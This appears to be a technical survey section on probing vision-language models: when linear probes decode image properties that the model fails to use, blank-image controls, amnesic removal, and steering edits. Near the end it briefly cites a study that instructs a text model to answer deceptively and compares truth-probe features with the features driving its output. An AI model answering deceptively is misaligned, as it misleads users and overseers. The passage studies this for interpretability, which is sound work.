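Zhang's scores are averages over all questions. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) looks only at the questions that a model gets wrong and estimates what share of them comes from each of two kinds of failure. In a visual-representation failure, the model's visual representations lack the evidence for the correct answer. In a visual-utilization failure, they contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it. A better image encoder would help with the first kind of failure but not the second.

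They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B (a version of LLaVA-NeXT) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their probe applies the logit lens, which Takishita and colleagues also used, to the image tokens. If the question is about the colour of a yellow car, the probe takes the image tokens inside the annotated box around the car and computes, at each layer, the fraction of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". A logistic regression then combines the scores from all the layers to decide whether the evidence is there. A separate probe has to confirm that the model can locate the car. On held-out examples, the combined probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

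#### Bounds for an imperfect probe

Even a good probe misses some evidence and finds some that isn't there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore run it on two altered versions of each picture. One adds noise to the object, which weakens the evidence, and the other blurs everything except the object, which should make the evidence easier to find. Let *u* be the true share of errors with the evidence present. Among the errors, let *m* be the share in which the probe misses the evidence on the original pictures and *m₋* the share on the noisy ones. Let *d* be the share in which it detects the evidence on the original pictures and *d₊* the share on the blurred ones. Then

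1 − m / m₋ ≤ u ≤ d / d₊

To see how the bounds work, suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. The probe detects the evidence in 700 of them and misses it in 300, so the simple estimate of *u* is 70%. It misses the evidence in 750 cases on the noisy pictures and detects it in 875 cases on the blurred pictures.

The probe detected the evidence in 700 of the 1,000 errors and failed to detect it in 300. If it fails to detect absent evidence at least as often as it did on the noisy pictures (75% of the time), then at most 300 / 0.75 = 400 errors lack the evidence, so at least 60% have it. If it detects present evidence at least as often as it did on the blurred pictures (87.5% of the time), then at most 700 / 0.875 = 800 errors have it. Under these two assumptions, the true share lies between 60% and 80%.

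#### The estimates and the assumption behind them

By the simple estimate, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilization failures, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The upper bounds add little, because blurring the background raised the detection rate only slightly.

The lower bounds are only as reliable as the assumption about noise, which nobody can check directly because the true presence of the evidence is hidden. The assumption could fail if the probe responds to associations instead of visual evidence. Image tokens showing a table might rank "wood" highly even if nothing in them indicates what this table is made of. In a clean picture, the probe would report evidence that the model doesn't have. Noise over the table could remove both the object and the association, so the probe would report no evidence more often on noisy pictures than in the cases the assumption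 is meant to cover. In the invented example, if the probe reported no evidence in only half of the cases that truly lack it, the lower bound would fall from 60% to 40%.

The published figures imply that the bounds assume a miss rate of at least 69% for LLaVA and 77% for Qwen when the evidence is absent. Utilization failures would drop to half of all errors if the true miss rate were as low as 31% for LLaVA or 60% for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors are utilization failures is therefore quite robust for LLaVA and more fragile for Qwen.

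The term "utilization failure" also covers different kinds of error. The probe has an advantage because it reads the tokens inside a box, and the model is not given the box. An error counts as a utilization failure whether the model attends to the wrong car or never carries the colour to the answer position. The probe can also accept "yellow" when it ranks above most colours but not all of them, so the wrong answer may have had stronger support than the right one.

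To test whether their distinction predicts which errors can be corrected, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text token to the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained despite the added attention to the object.

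### Counting, and answers that ignore the image

Counting errors also occur when a probe can read the right number. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four small models pictures of one to nine objects and trained probes on the last prompt token, some to predict the true count and others to predict the count the model would give. Most types of probe recovered the true count well, and their accuracy levelled off in earlier layers for the true count than for the model's own count. The two sets of probes also had poorly aligned weights, which the researchers take as a sign that the model stores the correct count in one set of directions and forms its answer along another. As with CLIP's image and text probes, differing weights are only suggestive. Zhang reports that *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang,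 Hou and colleagues, 2026) places the problem at a similar point, the step that maps a quantity to a number word.

A third set of probes predicted whether the model was about to miscount. El-Shangiti and colleagues used them to decide which questions to ask again, telling the model that its previous answer was wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6, with the largest gains where the probes detected errors best. A probe can therefore extract a useful signal that the model does not use in its first answer.

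Some models barely respond to the image on these tasks. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the CLIP-based model scored 62.3% on depth with the picture and 61.8% with a blank one. On matching parts, it scored 29.7% and 29.8%. The shares of A, B, C and D among its answers also stayed much the same, although its answers to individual questions may have changed. A model that responds this little to the image may still attend to the right part of it. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of models from several families attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Attention weights show where a token reads from, but not how the model uses the information.

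### The decoder as a probe set by its prompt

With a fixed prompt *q*, a language decoder is itself a classifier of the image tokens *V*, and its answer is some function f(V; q). The decoder's weights stay the same from one question to the next, and the prompt determines which classifier they implement. "What breed is this dog?" and "How many dogs are there?" therefore set up different classifiers. The prefix that Li and colleagues trained for GPT-2 works the same way.

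A readout gap compares two classifiers prepared in different ways. Researchers fit the linear probe to hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, but they set up the decoder through the wording of a question, sometimes with no examples. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the linear probes and the functions f(V; q) are two families of predictors, and neither contains the other. The gap can therefore be negative, as it was on spatial relations, where LLaVA-1.5's responses outperformed the probe on its encoder.

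Prompt tuning can test how much of the gap between probe and model comes from the wording of the prompt. Ten trainable vectors of width 4,096 contain 40,960 parameters, more than the 16,388 in a linear probe with four labels at the same width. Fu and colleagues gave their models that many trainable parameters and 1,000 labelled examples, and most of the gap remained. On those tasks, training alone doesn't explain the probe's advantage. The frozen decoder seems to have had no well-matched classifier that a change of prompt could easily reach.

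Some tasks may not require changing the model's weights. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compares models' answers to abstract reasoning problems with those of a linear classifier on their visual embeddings, and finds that most models seem unable to do better than the classifier. For problems that depended on semantic concepts, activating pathways the model already had was enough to remove this limit, but problems about complex relations required changes to the weights. Matching a point in one picture to a point in another also involves a relation, and Zhang's models improved at it by 25 to 28 points after training changed how 16 or 32 of their attention heads compare the two pictures.

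## Does the decoded property come from the image?

People can often guess the answer to a question about an image from the question alone. Most would answer "above" to "Where is the window in relation to the sink?" without seeing the kitchen, and language models have learned similar expectations from text. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when they received no image, although part of that may come from lucky guesses among the listed options.

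The decoder's hidden states can contain a guess based on the question, and a probe can read it. An image encoder that never receives the question cannot contain such a guess. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checked this by attaching unrelated images to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Probes on the averaged projector output could identify the category of the attached image, but they identified the category that the question called for only 5.5% to 7.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

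*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model gives nearly the same answer with and without the image. Probes could detect this behaviour in the decoder, but not in the encoder or the projector. Many of the examples were pairs of differently worded questions about one image, where only one question produced the behaviour. The encoder's output is identical for both questions, so no probe on it could have told them apart.

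In the decoder, the order of the prompt affects what probes can read from image tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes on these tokens to tell whether an object was the one a task description referred to. When the description came before the image, accuracy rose from about 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle or late layers. With no text, or with text that only described objects, accuracy stayed at 50%.

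### Camera directions with and without the image

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decoder probe's success depends on the image. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and questions about where one object in a room is relative to another, from the camera's perspective. The questions come from *ViewSpatial-Bench*, a benchmark that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) generated partly from 3D scans of rooms.

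Liao and colleagues kept the 1,047 questions whose answer lies on a single axis: left or right, above or below, front or back. They measured the model's responses as a choice between the two ends of the axis, in random order. They then replaced the image with a grey one of the same size and asked again. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer position, reduced to 50 dimensions, with the best layer reported for each axis. The scores are in percent:

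| Axis | Questions | Probe | Probe, shuffled labels | Response, real image | Response, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9 | 57 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1 | 63 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front or back | 153 | 77.2 | 55 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

For left and right, the model uses the image to answer correctly, since its accuracy falls to chance without it. For above and below, removing the image makes no difference, so Liao and colleagues conclude that the model guesses from its priors. For front and back, the model does worse with the image than without it, which they interpret as the model detecting the relation but reporting it the wrong way round.

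Liao and colleagues found 64 neurons whose activity best separated "above" from "below" and edited the hidden states to amplify their combined signal by a fixed factor. This raised above-below accuracy by 20.5 points with the real image and 19.1 points with a grey one, so the edit was almost entirely strengthening something that did not depend on the image. Without the grey-image test, the results would have looked like knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. Above and below had the highest probe accuracy and a large readout gap, and the edit raised accuracy from 58.5% to 79% while barely changing left-right accuracy.

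Other edits do pass this control. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), an edit to the hidden states shifted the output by 0.156 in a Qwen model and 0.168 in a LLaVA model with the original images. With a blank canvas instead, the effect was within 0.04 of zero, although the sample was small.

### Other substitutes and other models

A grey image is unlike anything a model normally receives, so Liao and colleagues also tried black images, random noise, images with scrambled patches, and real photographs from other questions about the same axis. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two answers. For left and right, it was 82.6% with the correct image and between 47.4% and 54.1% with the five substitutes. For front and back, it was 31.6% with the correct image and between 42.7% and 48.9% with the substitutes.

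Accuracy varied more for "above" and "below". It was 69.8% with the correct image, 68.6% with the wrong photograph and 70.3% with the grey image, but only 60.5% with scrambled patches. Scrambled patches can evidently disrupt a guess that does not otherwise depend on the image.

The researchers repeated the experiment on thirteen more models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters and language models from six families in all. Left-right accuracy was between 66% and 88% in eleven of the fourteen models and near chance in the three others, SmolVLM-2.2B, Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen-3B, which are all small. The researchers mention only SmolVLM as an exception. All eleven scored below 50% on front and back, and the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored lowest, at 22.4%. The probes read above and below with 87% to 97% accuracy in every model that the researchers count as capable.

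### Can a preference for "above" explain 94%?

Liao and colleagues attribute the 94% probe score to a linearly readable default towards "above". A constant default cannot produce that score, because if every hidden state leaned equally towards "above", the probe could do no better than always choose the more common answer, "below", which is correct for 69% of the questions. Something in the image or the question must therefore vary with the label.

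The model's answers show that something in the question does. Let *a* be the share of "above" questions it answered correctly with the grey image, and *b* the share of "below" questions. The published scores give

0.31a + 0.69b = 0.596

(a + b) / 2 = 0.703

so *a* is about 0.98 and *b* about 0.42. A constant answer of "above" would make *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0. The model does lean towards "above", but it leans much harder when "above" is correct, without having seen the room.

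Apart from the image, the object names are the most likely clue to the answer. On Hugging Face's *ViewSpatial Bench* page, three sample questions are about the window and the sink in the same room, and the answer to each is "above". Windows are usually above sinks and tables are usually below televisions, so a probe could learn to predict many vertical relations from the names alone.

Two further results suggest that the question contains a lot of this information. After the edit, the model answered about 79% of the vertical questions correctly with a grey image, ten points better than always choosing "below". Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of 94.6% on the vertical axis, and Liao and colleagues classify that result too as independent of the image. If they are right, the wording of the questions is almost enough to determine the answers, and a probe can score 94% without visual information.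 Their conclusion about the vertical axis is therefore plausible, but the explanation is probably knowledge of where things usually are, combined with a bias towards "above".

The answer options could also have leaked the label. The original benchmark lists four options, and the wrong ones depend on which one is correct. In the Hugging Face sample, five of the six above-or-below questions include the correct answer, "above" or "down", but not the other word. A probe could then succeed by detecting which word was in the prompt. The two-option version removes this leak because it always offers both. Liao and colleagues don't specify which version produced the hidden states for their probe.

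Training the probe on hidden states from the grey images would test this directly. Liao and colleagues used grey images to measure responses and the effect of the edit, but they report no such probe. If the probe still reached about 94%, the image would add nothing that a linear probe can read. If it reached only 80%, the decoder would contain both the model's guess and visual information about the vertical axis that the model doesn't use. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

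### Is front and back reversed in the model or in the labels?

The model answered 48 of the 153 front-back questions correctly with the image and 69 with the grey one, and each accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points. The result also repeats across models, which is better evidence that accuracy is below chance.

It is less clear that the models are at fault. In ordinary English, a chair is in front of the blinds if it is nearer to the viewer. In the Hugging Face sample, a chair is "back-down" from some blinds, a table is "back-down" from a door, and blinds are "front-up" from a box. Blinds and doors are at the edge of a room, so they are usually farther from the camera than the furniture. These labels make sense if "front" means farther ahead of the camera. A model that perceived depth correctly and used the ordinary meaning would then score below chance, and better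 models would score lower.

A few sample questions can't settle this, but other results are consistent with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99.5% of front-behind questions correctly on another benchmark, What'sUp, and 72.8% of questions about which object is closer to the camera on a third, 3DSRBench. In both cases its accuracy depended on the image. Rotating Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states by about 180 degrees in one plane raised its front-back accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%, close to the 78.6% that swapping all its answers would have given. Liao and colleagues also suspect a conflict with the benchmark's convention. When they reworded the question as "closer" or "farther", accuracy stayed at 32.7%, but the labels would still have been reversed if they translated "front" as "closer".

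Under either explanation, the result with the grey image shows that the errors depend on the image of the room. Probing can't show which explanation is correct, because training fits the probe to whatever convention the labels follow.

### Repeating the probe without the image

A study of decoder space should therefore run both the probe and the response three times: with the correct image, with a blank one and with a real but mismatched one. For each, it should report

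contribution of the image = accuracy with the correct image − accuracy with the substitute

With the grey substitute, this value for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses is +33.0 points on left and right, −1.1 on above and below, and −13.7 on front and back. All three values are unknown for the probe.

Researchers should train a new probe on the hidden states from each image substitute, since a probe trained with real images can fail when those states shift, even if they still encode the property.

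Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, ran this control at the decoder's image positions. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and turned them grey. Probes then had to predict the typical colour, out of ten, for kinds of object not in the training data. In three vision-language models, the best probes reached 41% to 43% accuracy. With blank images, they stayed close to 14%, the score for always choosing the most common colour.

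The signal depends on the image, even though the pixels no longer contained the colour. The image encoders that Chen and colleagues tested could also predict typical colours from grey photographs, probably by recognising something about the object. Passing a blank-image control therefore shows that the image contributes, but the model may still be inferring the property from what usually accompanies the objects in the image.

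The usual baselines don't replace this control because they don't measure what a trained probe can learn from the questions. Chandhok and colleagues tested Vicuna without images, which measures what an untuned language model guesses. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which breaks the answer's link to the question as well as to the image. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can learn a lot from the questions without seeing any images. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, their model scored 24.7% without training. After training on some of the benchmark's questions, it scored 42.7% on the rest. In the depth questions of another benchmark, CV-Bench, books were the closer object 60 times out of 64.

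A simpler check is to train a classifier on the question text alone. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (*Senses Wide Shut*, 2026) trained probes on models that take video and sound, to detect whether a question about a film clip contained a false visual detail, such as a blue shirt when the shirt was maroon. In seven of their eight models, the probes were 76.5% to 86.0% accurate. Always answering "no false detail" would score about 67%, but a classifier using only the question text reached 73.4%. The researchers then removed the part of each hidden state that the question text could predict, and new probes scored 76.7% to 80.7%. The video does seem to contribute, but much less than a comparison with 67% would suggest.

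Most of the information at the question tokens can also come from the image. *Reason Through the Latent!* (2026) took the hidden states at these tokens from a middle layer and passed only those to the remaining layers. The model was 75.4% accurate when the states came from a run with the image and 35.6% when they came from a run without it.

### Choosing the substitute and the test images

No substitute removes the image and leaves everything else the same. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA without an image did consistently worse than Vicuna, its own language model, on ordinary text questions. A low score without the image may therefore partly reflect how poorly the model handles a missing image, which exaggerates the image's contribution. A mismatched photograph is a more natural input, but it can understate that contribution because it may share the property being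 probed. Another picture of a kitchen, for example, probably also has its window above its sink. If scores are similar with no image and with a mismatched one, neither problem is likely to be large.

How researchers split the data also matters. If a dataset has questions about the same window and sink for three frames of one room, a probe trained on two of the frames can recognise the third. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) trained probes on 355 pairs of images and kept both images of a pair on the same side of every split, so the probe had to generalise to new scenes. Liao and colleagues describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping frames from the same room together.

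Images that contradict expectations can show whether a decoded property comes from the image or from the model's prior knowledge. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures with unusual counts, such as a drawing of a five-legged dog, and trained a non-linear probe at the last prompt token of every layer to predict the count. The probe could decode both the true count and the familiar one from many layers, but the late layers increasingly favoured the familiar one. When Qwen models answered with the familiar count, the probe had put more than 50% probability on the true count at some earlier layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the 7-billion one.

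## Does the model use what the probe decodes?

Even when a Qwen model answers "four" for a drawing of a five-legged dog, a probe can often read the true count from the model's middle layers. The decoded count seems to have no influence on the answer, but researchers can confirm that only by editing the hidden states.

A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use, because each later layer extracts only what its own matrices pick out. For example, when the model chooses between "four" and "five" at the last layer, the choice depends on one direction in the hidden state, the difference between the two words' rows in the vocabulary matrix. A hidden state of width 4,096 has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to that one, and a probe can use any of them even though they don't affect the choice.

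A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to how the model stores a property. Suppose the hidden state is (s + 3n, n), where s is +1 for a red flower and −1 for a blue one, and n is an unrelated property that varies widely between photographs, such as lighting. The only linear rule that always gets the colour right subtracts three times the second entry from the first, so the probe's direction is (1, −3). But changing the flower's colour moves the hidden state along (1, 0). An edit along the probe's direction would mostly change the second entry, which stores the lighting.

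### Editing a hidden state

Let v be a vector of length 1, such as the probe's weights after rescaling. Researchers mostly use three edits:

- remove the direction: h′ = h − (h · v)v
- replace the hidden state with an average μ: h′ = μ
- add the direction with a chosen strength β: h′ = h + βv

If removing a direction lowers accuracy, the model's answer probably depended on something in that direction. Replacing image tokens, as Neo and colleagues did in LLaVA-1.5, shows only whether those token positions matter. Adding a direction tests whether later layers respond to it, and they may respond even if ordinary images hardly vary along it.

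Researchers can also replace a hidden state with one from a run on another input, so that the later layers receive a state that the model does produce. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such swaps and measures the probability that the model then gives to the answer the swap should produce. It runs them only on examples that the model answers correctly, which keeps noise out of the results but also excludes the errors that make up a readout gap.

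### Amnesic probing and the main objection to it

The removal test comes from research on text models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's hidden states, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this on what remained until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict a masked word.

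A probe for broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, was 84.4% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common label. Removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 54.6%. A probe for the ends of phrases was about as accurate, at 83.2% compared with 58.5% for the most common label. But removing phrase-end information left word prediction accuracy at 56.2%, close to the 57.3% after random removal. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, although this comparison covers only six properties.

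Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. If this restores accuracy, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech. For grammatical roles, the procedure removed so many directions that accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as after removing random directions, so the test was uninformative for that property.

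Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to find one property also uses others that occur with it, so removing the probe's direction damages those other properties as well. They prove that this can happen even when the target property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a classifier tells beagles from bloodhounds by their ears, and all the beagles but none of the bloodhounds are photographed on grass. The hidden state has one entry for ears and one for grass, and equals (2, 1) for beagles and (−2, −1) for bloodhounds. A probe for grass could separate the two groups perfectly using the second entry alone, with a gap of 2 between them. But training a linear classifier tends to favour a wider gap, and a probe along (2, 1) has a gap of about 4.5. Removing the direction (2, 1) turns both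 hidden states into (0, 0). The classifier can then no longer tell the breeds apart, so an amnesic test would wrongly suggest that it had relied on the grass.

Kumar and colleagues found that using a probe to remove a concept can ruin a classifier that does not rely on that concept. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples that all contained a negation word such as "nobody" or all lacked one, so it could not have learned to rely on negation. They then removed negation using probes trained on data where negation and contradiction were correlated, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This happened at every nonzero level of correlation they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

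More precise removal methods solve part of the problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for fine-grained parts of speech, with the word visible. Word prediction accuracy was 14.6% after the original method but only 4.9% after removing as many random directions, so the drop was not evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information. Mean projection, which uses the class averages to find one direction per class, removed only 45 directions. Accuracy was then 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after random removal.

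Precision alone doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' objection, however. In the dog example, the difference between the class averages also points along (2, 1), so mean projection would erase information about the ears as well as the grass. It is safer to collect examples in which ears and grass vary independently.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring the edits themselves. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the intended property, selectivity measures how little it changes other properties, and their harmonic mean is the reliability score. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but gets a low reliability score because it has low completeness.

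### Eleven properties of a diagram

Synthetic pictures let researchers vary each property separately. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* used diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows and tested mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. Four of its eleven properties concern node A: its colour, shape, and numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows. Five concern nodes A and B: whether an arrow joins them, that arrow's colour, style and direction, and whether a two-step path leads from A to B. The other two are the total number of arrows and the number of nodes labelled A.

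The model named node A's colour correctly 95.5% of the time and the arrow's colour 80.6%. It scored 53.9% on the arrow's direction, where guessing gives 50%, and 55.9% on two-step paths. Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 scored between 49.5% and 50.0% on direction.

The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of the image encoder and at the decoder's image and question positions. In pilot runs, some probes for node A's colour were 100% accurate because they predicted the colour in their patch, without identifying node A. To block this shortcut, they added an equal number of training diagrams without the target, which the probe had to label "absent". A probe that only predicts local colour gets all of those wrong. They then tested the probes on node layouts not in the training set.

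Probes for node properties and counts became more accurate in deeper encoder layers and stayed about as accurate through the connector and the decoder's image positions. Node properties were easiest to read near node A, but in LLaVA-1.5 they were easier to read from the background than from the node itself. Counts were readable almost everywhere, including on the blank background. Probes for the arrow's properties stayed near the guessing rate in the encoder.

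Within the question, probe accuracy for most properties jumped at the words that name the node or the arrow. For each property, the question was the same for every diagram, so the probe can't have learned the answer from the wording. The decoder must have brought the information over from the image. The researchers report that the arrow's direction is decodable, even though the model rarely does better than guessing when asked about it. Accuracy on two-step paths was only slightly above guessing.

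The scores at the image positions are somewhat inflated. For each test layout, the researchers took the best-scoring position in a layer, so luck raises each layout's score, and averaging over the layouts doesn't remove this bias. The "absent" label lowers the scores, since a probe that wrongly answers "absent" scores nothing on a diagram that contains the target. The published criterion for success, any accuracy above the guessing rate, accounts for neither effect.

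### Replacing the patches

The researchers next took every patch where the probe did better than chance and replaced its hidden state with an average one. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random patches. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost in the first case than in the second.

| Property | Response, unedited | Encoder layer 14 | Encoder layer 27 | Decoder layer 0 | Decoder layer 18 | Decoder layer 35 |
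|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node shape | 78.4 | 46.7 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Arrows entering node A | 53.7 | 24.0 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Arrow colour | 80.6 | 4.8 | 32.9 | 28.8 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Arrow direction | 53.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

The model needs the patches from which a probe can decode the node's shape. But those patches lie around node A, and replacing them also erases the letter that identifies it. The model might fail because it can no longer find the node, so the test doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe's signal contributes to the answer. Removing only the probe's direction at those patches would test this more directly.

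The experiment could not have produced a positive result for the arrow's direction. The model scores 53.9% on this two-way question, so its accuracy can fall only about four points before it reaches chance, and erasing a signal the model doesn't use looks the same as erasing one it uses badly. This limits the study's main finding, since the replacement test can't assess the properties with the most striking readout gaps. An edit that might raise accuracy would be more informative. For example, researchers could copy in the hidden states from a diagram with the arrow reversed and check whether the answer reverses.

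For the count of all arrows, the probe beat guessing at nearly every patch, so the probe-selected and random conditions both replaced the whole image and the difference was zero. When the researchers replaced only the half of the patches where the probe was most accurate, the model's accuracy fell by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than with random patches, except at the decoder's last layer.

The pattern largely held on flowcharts. Replacing the patches where node colour was readable lowered the model's score by up to 76.8 points more than replacing random ones. The model scored exactly 50.0% on arrow direction, as it would if it gave the same answer every time.

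### Directions that do change the answer

Some directions found in hidden states clearly influence what a model reports. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose as blue by editing its projected image tokens. If a is the direction for the colour in the photograph and b the direction for the new colour, the edit to each token is

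h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

The amount of blue they add equals the amount of red they take out, so tokens with no red component stay the same.

They used artificial pictures of coloured shapes to find the directions in two ways, by training a probe to detect the colour and by subtracting the average of all tokens from the average of the tokens that show the colour. They then applied the edits to 60 real photographs, for 300 colour changes per model, and counted how often the model reported the new colour. The third row of the table shows results for probe directions adjusted to fit a regular arrangement of colours and shapes.

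| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Class average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Adjusted probe weights | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

The class averages show that Qwen and Gemma do use colour in these tokens, although a researcher using only the probe's weights would have concluded that they ignore it. This fits the flower example, where the best direction for reading a colour differs from the direction along which the colour moves the hidden state. But the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The probes learned from pictures of several shapes, while the averages came from pictures of one, and the probe used a single direction both to choose which tokens to read and to classify them. A standard linear probe trained on the same pictures might have done better.

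A harder version used combinations such as "red square". The edit had to make the model report the new object and stop reporting the old one, without affecting a third object. Directions from class averages succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 35.9% for InternVL and 75.3% for Gemma. Raw probe directions succeeded in at most 2%. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction carries information from the image. Liao and colleagues found that their edit for "above" and "below" worked almost as well with a grey picture.

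### When reading and effect come apart

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images as they answered text-only questions. They found some directions that were easy to read but had no specific effect on the response, and others that were hard to read but had a large one. They subtracted the average hidden state for images from the average for text and removed the resulting direction. They compared the damage on spatial questions, such as whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start, with the damage on logic questions.

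Removing the direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B cut accuracy on the walking questions by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6 points. A probe using the full hidden state separated the two types of question perfectly at all 32 layers, probably because they use different words, so its accuracy did not show that layer 5 was special. A probe restricted to the single direction was also perfect at layer 5, but it stayed accurate up to layer 15.

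BAGEL processes images by separate routes for interpretation and generation. In the interpretation route, a probe on a single direction distinguished spatial from logic questions with 72.9% accuracy in the last layer, well above probes on random directions. Removing that direction did not hurt performance on spatial questions more than on logic questions. Removing 16 directions lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial questions and 32.3 on logic questions, so the spatial information seems to be mixed with information the model needs for all tasks.

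The opposite happened in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, the direction separated the question types only 54.0% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an average random direction. But removing it had a far larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions.

These comparisons are loose because the probes predicted which type of question the model had received, while the removal tests measured whether it answered correctly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removal reduced accuracy on questions about coloured objects but had almost no effect on the walking questions that the probe had to recognise. The experiments therefore show that probe accuracy is a poor way to find the layers and directions that matter for answering, but they do not show that the model failed to use the property the probe decoded.

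### Evidence from text-only models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truth probe weighs with what drives the output of Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model. The model judged factual statements true or false after an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 features in common, compared with the 0.6 expected by chance.

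Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for sensitivity to the output changed 10.5% of the answers, on average over five runs. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The largest effect for the shared features was about 27%. This ordering is partly due to the selection method, since the shared features had to score high on sensitivity to the output. The result for the probe-only features is more informative, because removing them changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared features did, but changed fewer answers.

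A direction may also become readable long before it has any effect. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six sizes of Pythia, a family of text models with public snapshots from throughout training. After 1,000 training steps, probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every size, while the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, a harmful effect in four and a helpful one in one. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect without providing a way to control the answer. This doesn't show that the models made no use of the property, because Savietto and colleagues got very different results from probe directions and class averages.

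### How the edits themselves can mislead

An edit can push a hidden state outside the range the later layers were trained on, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the property. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the edit. In Liquid, another of the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, removing half of the direction across the late layers lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 5.6 points more than on logic questions. Removing 55% raised the difference to 40.0 points, and removing all of it made the model fail at both.

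Random directions are the usual control, but they should change the hidden state by as much as the real edit does. In Chameleon-7B, the real edit lowered performance on spatial questions by 15.2 points more than on logic questions, while random edits of the same size lowered performance on spatial questions by 1.9 points less than on logic questions on average. The control for adding a direction was less favourable. Removing the direction at layer 5 and restoring it at the next layer recovered 8.0 points on the walking questions, but adding random directions of the same strength recovered 6.8 on average. Tiwari and colleagues also confirmed that the edited model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so invalid answers did not cause the drop.

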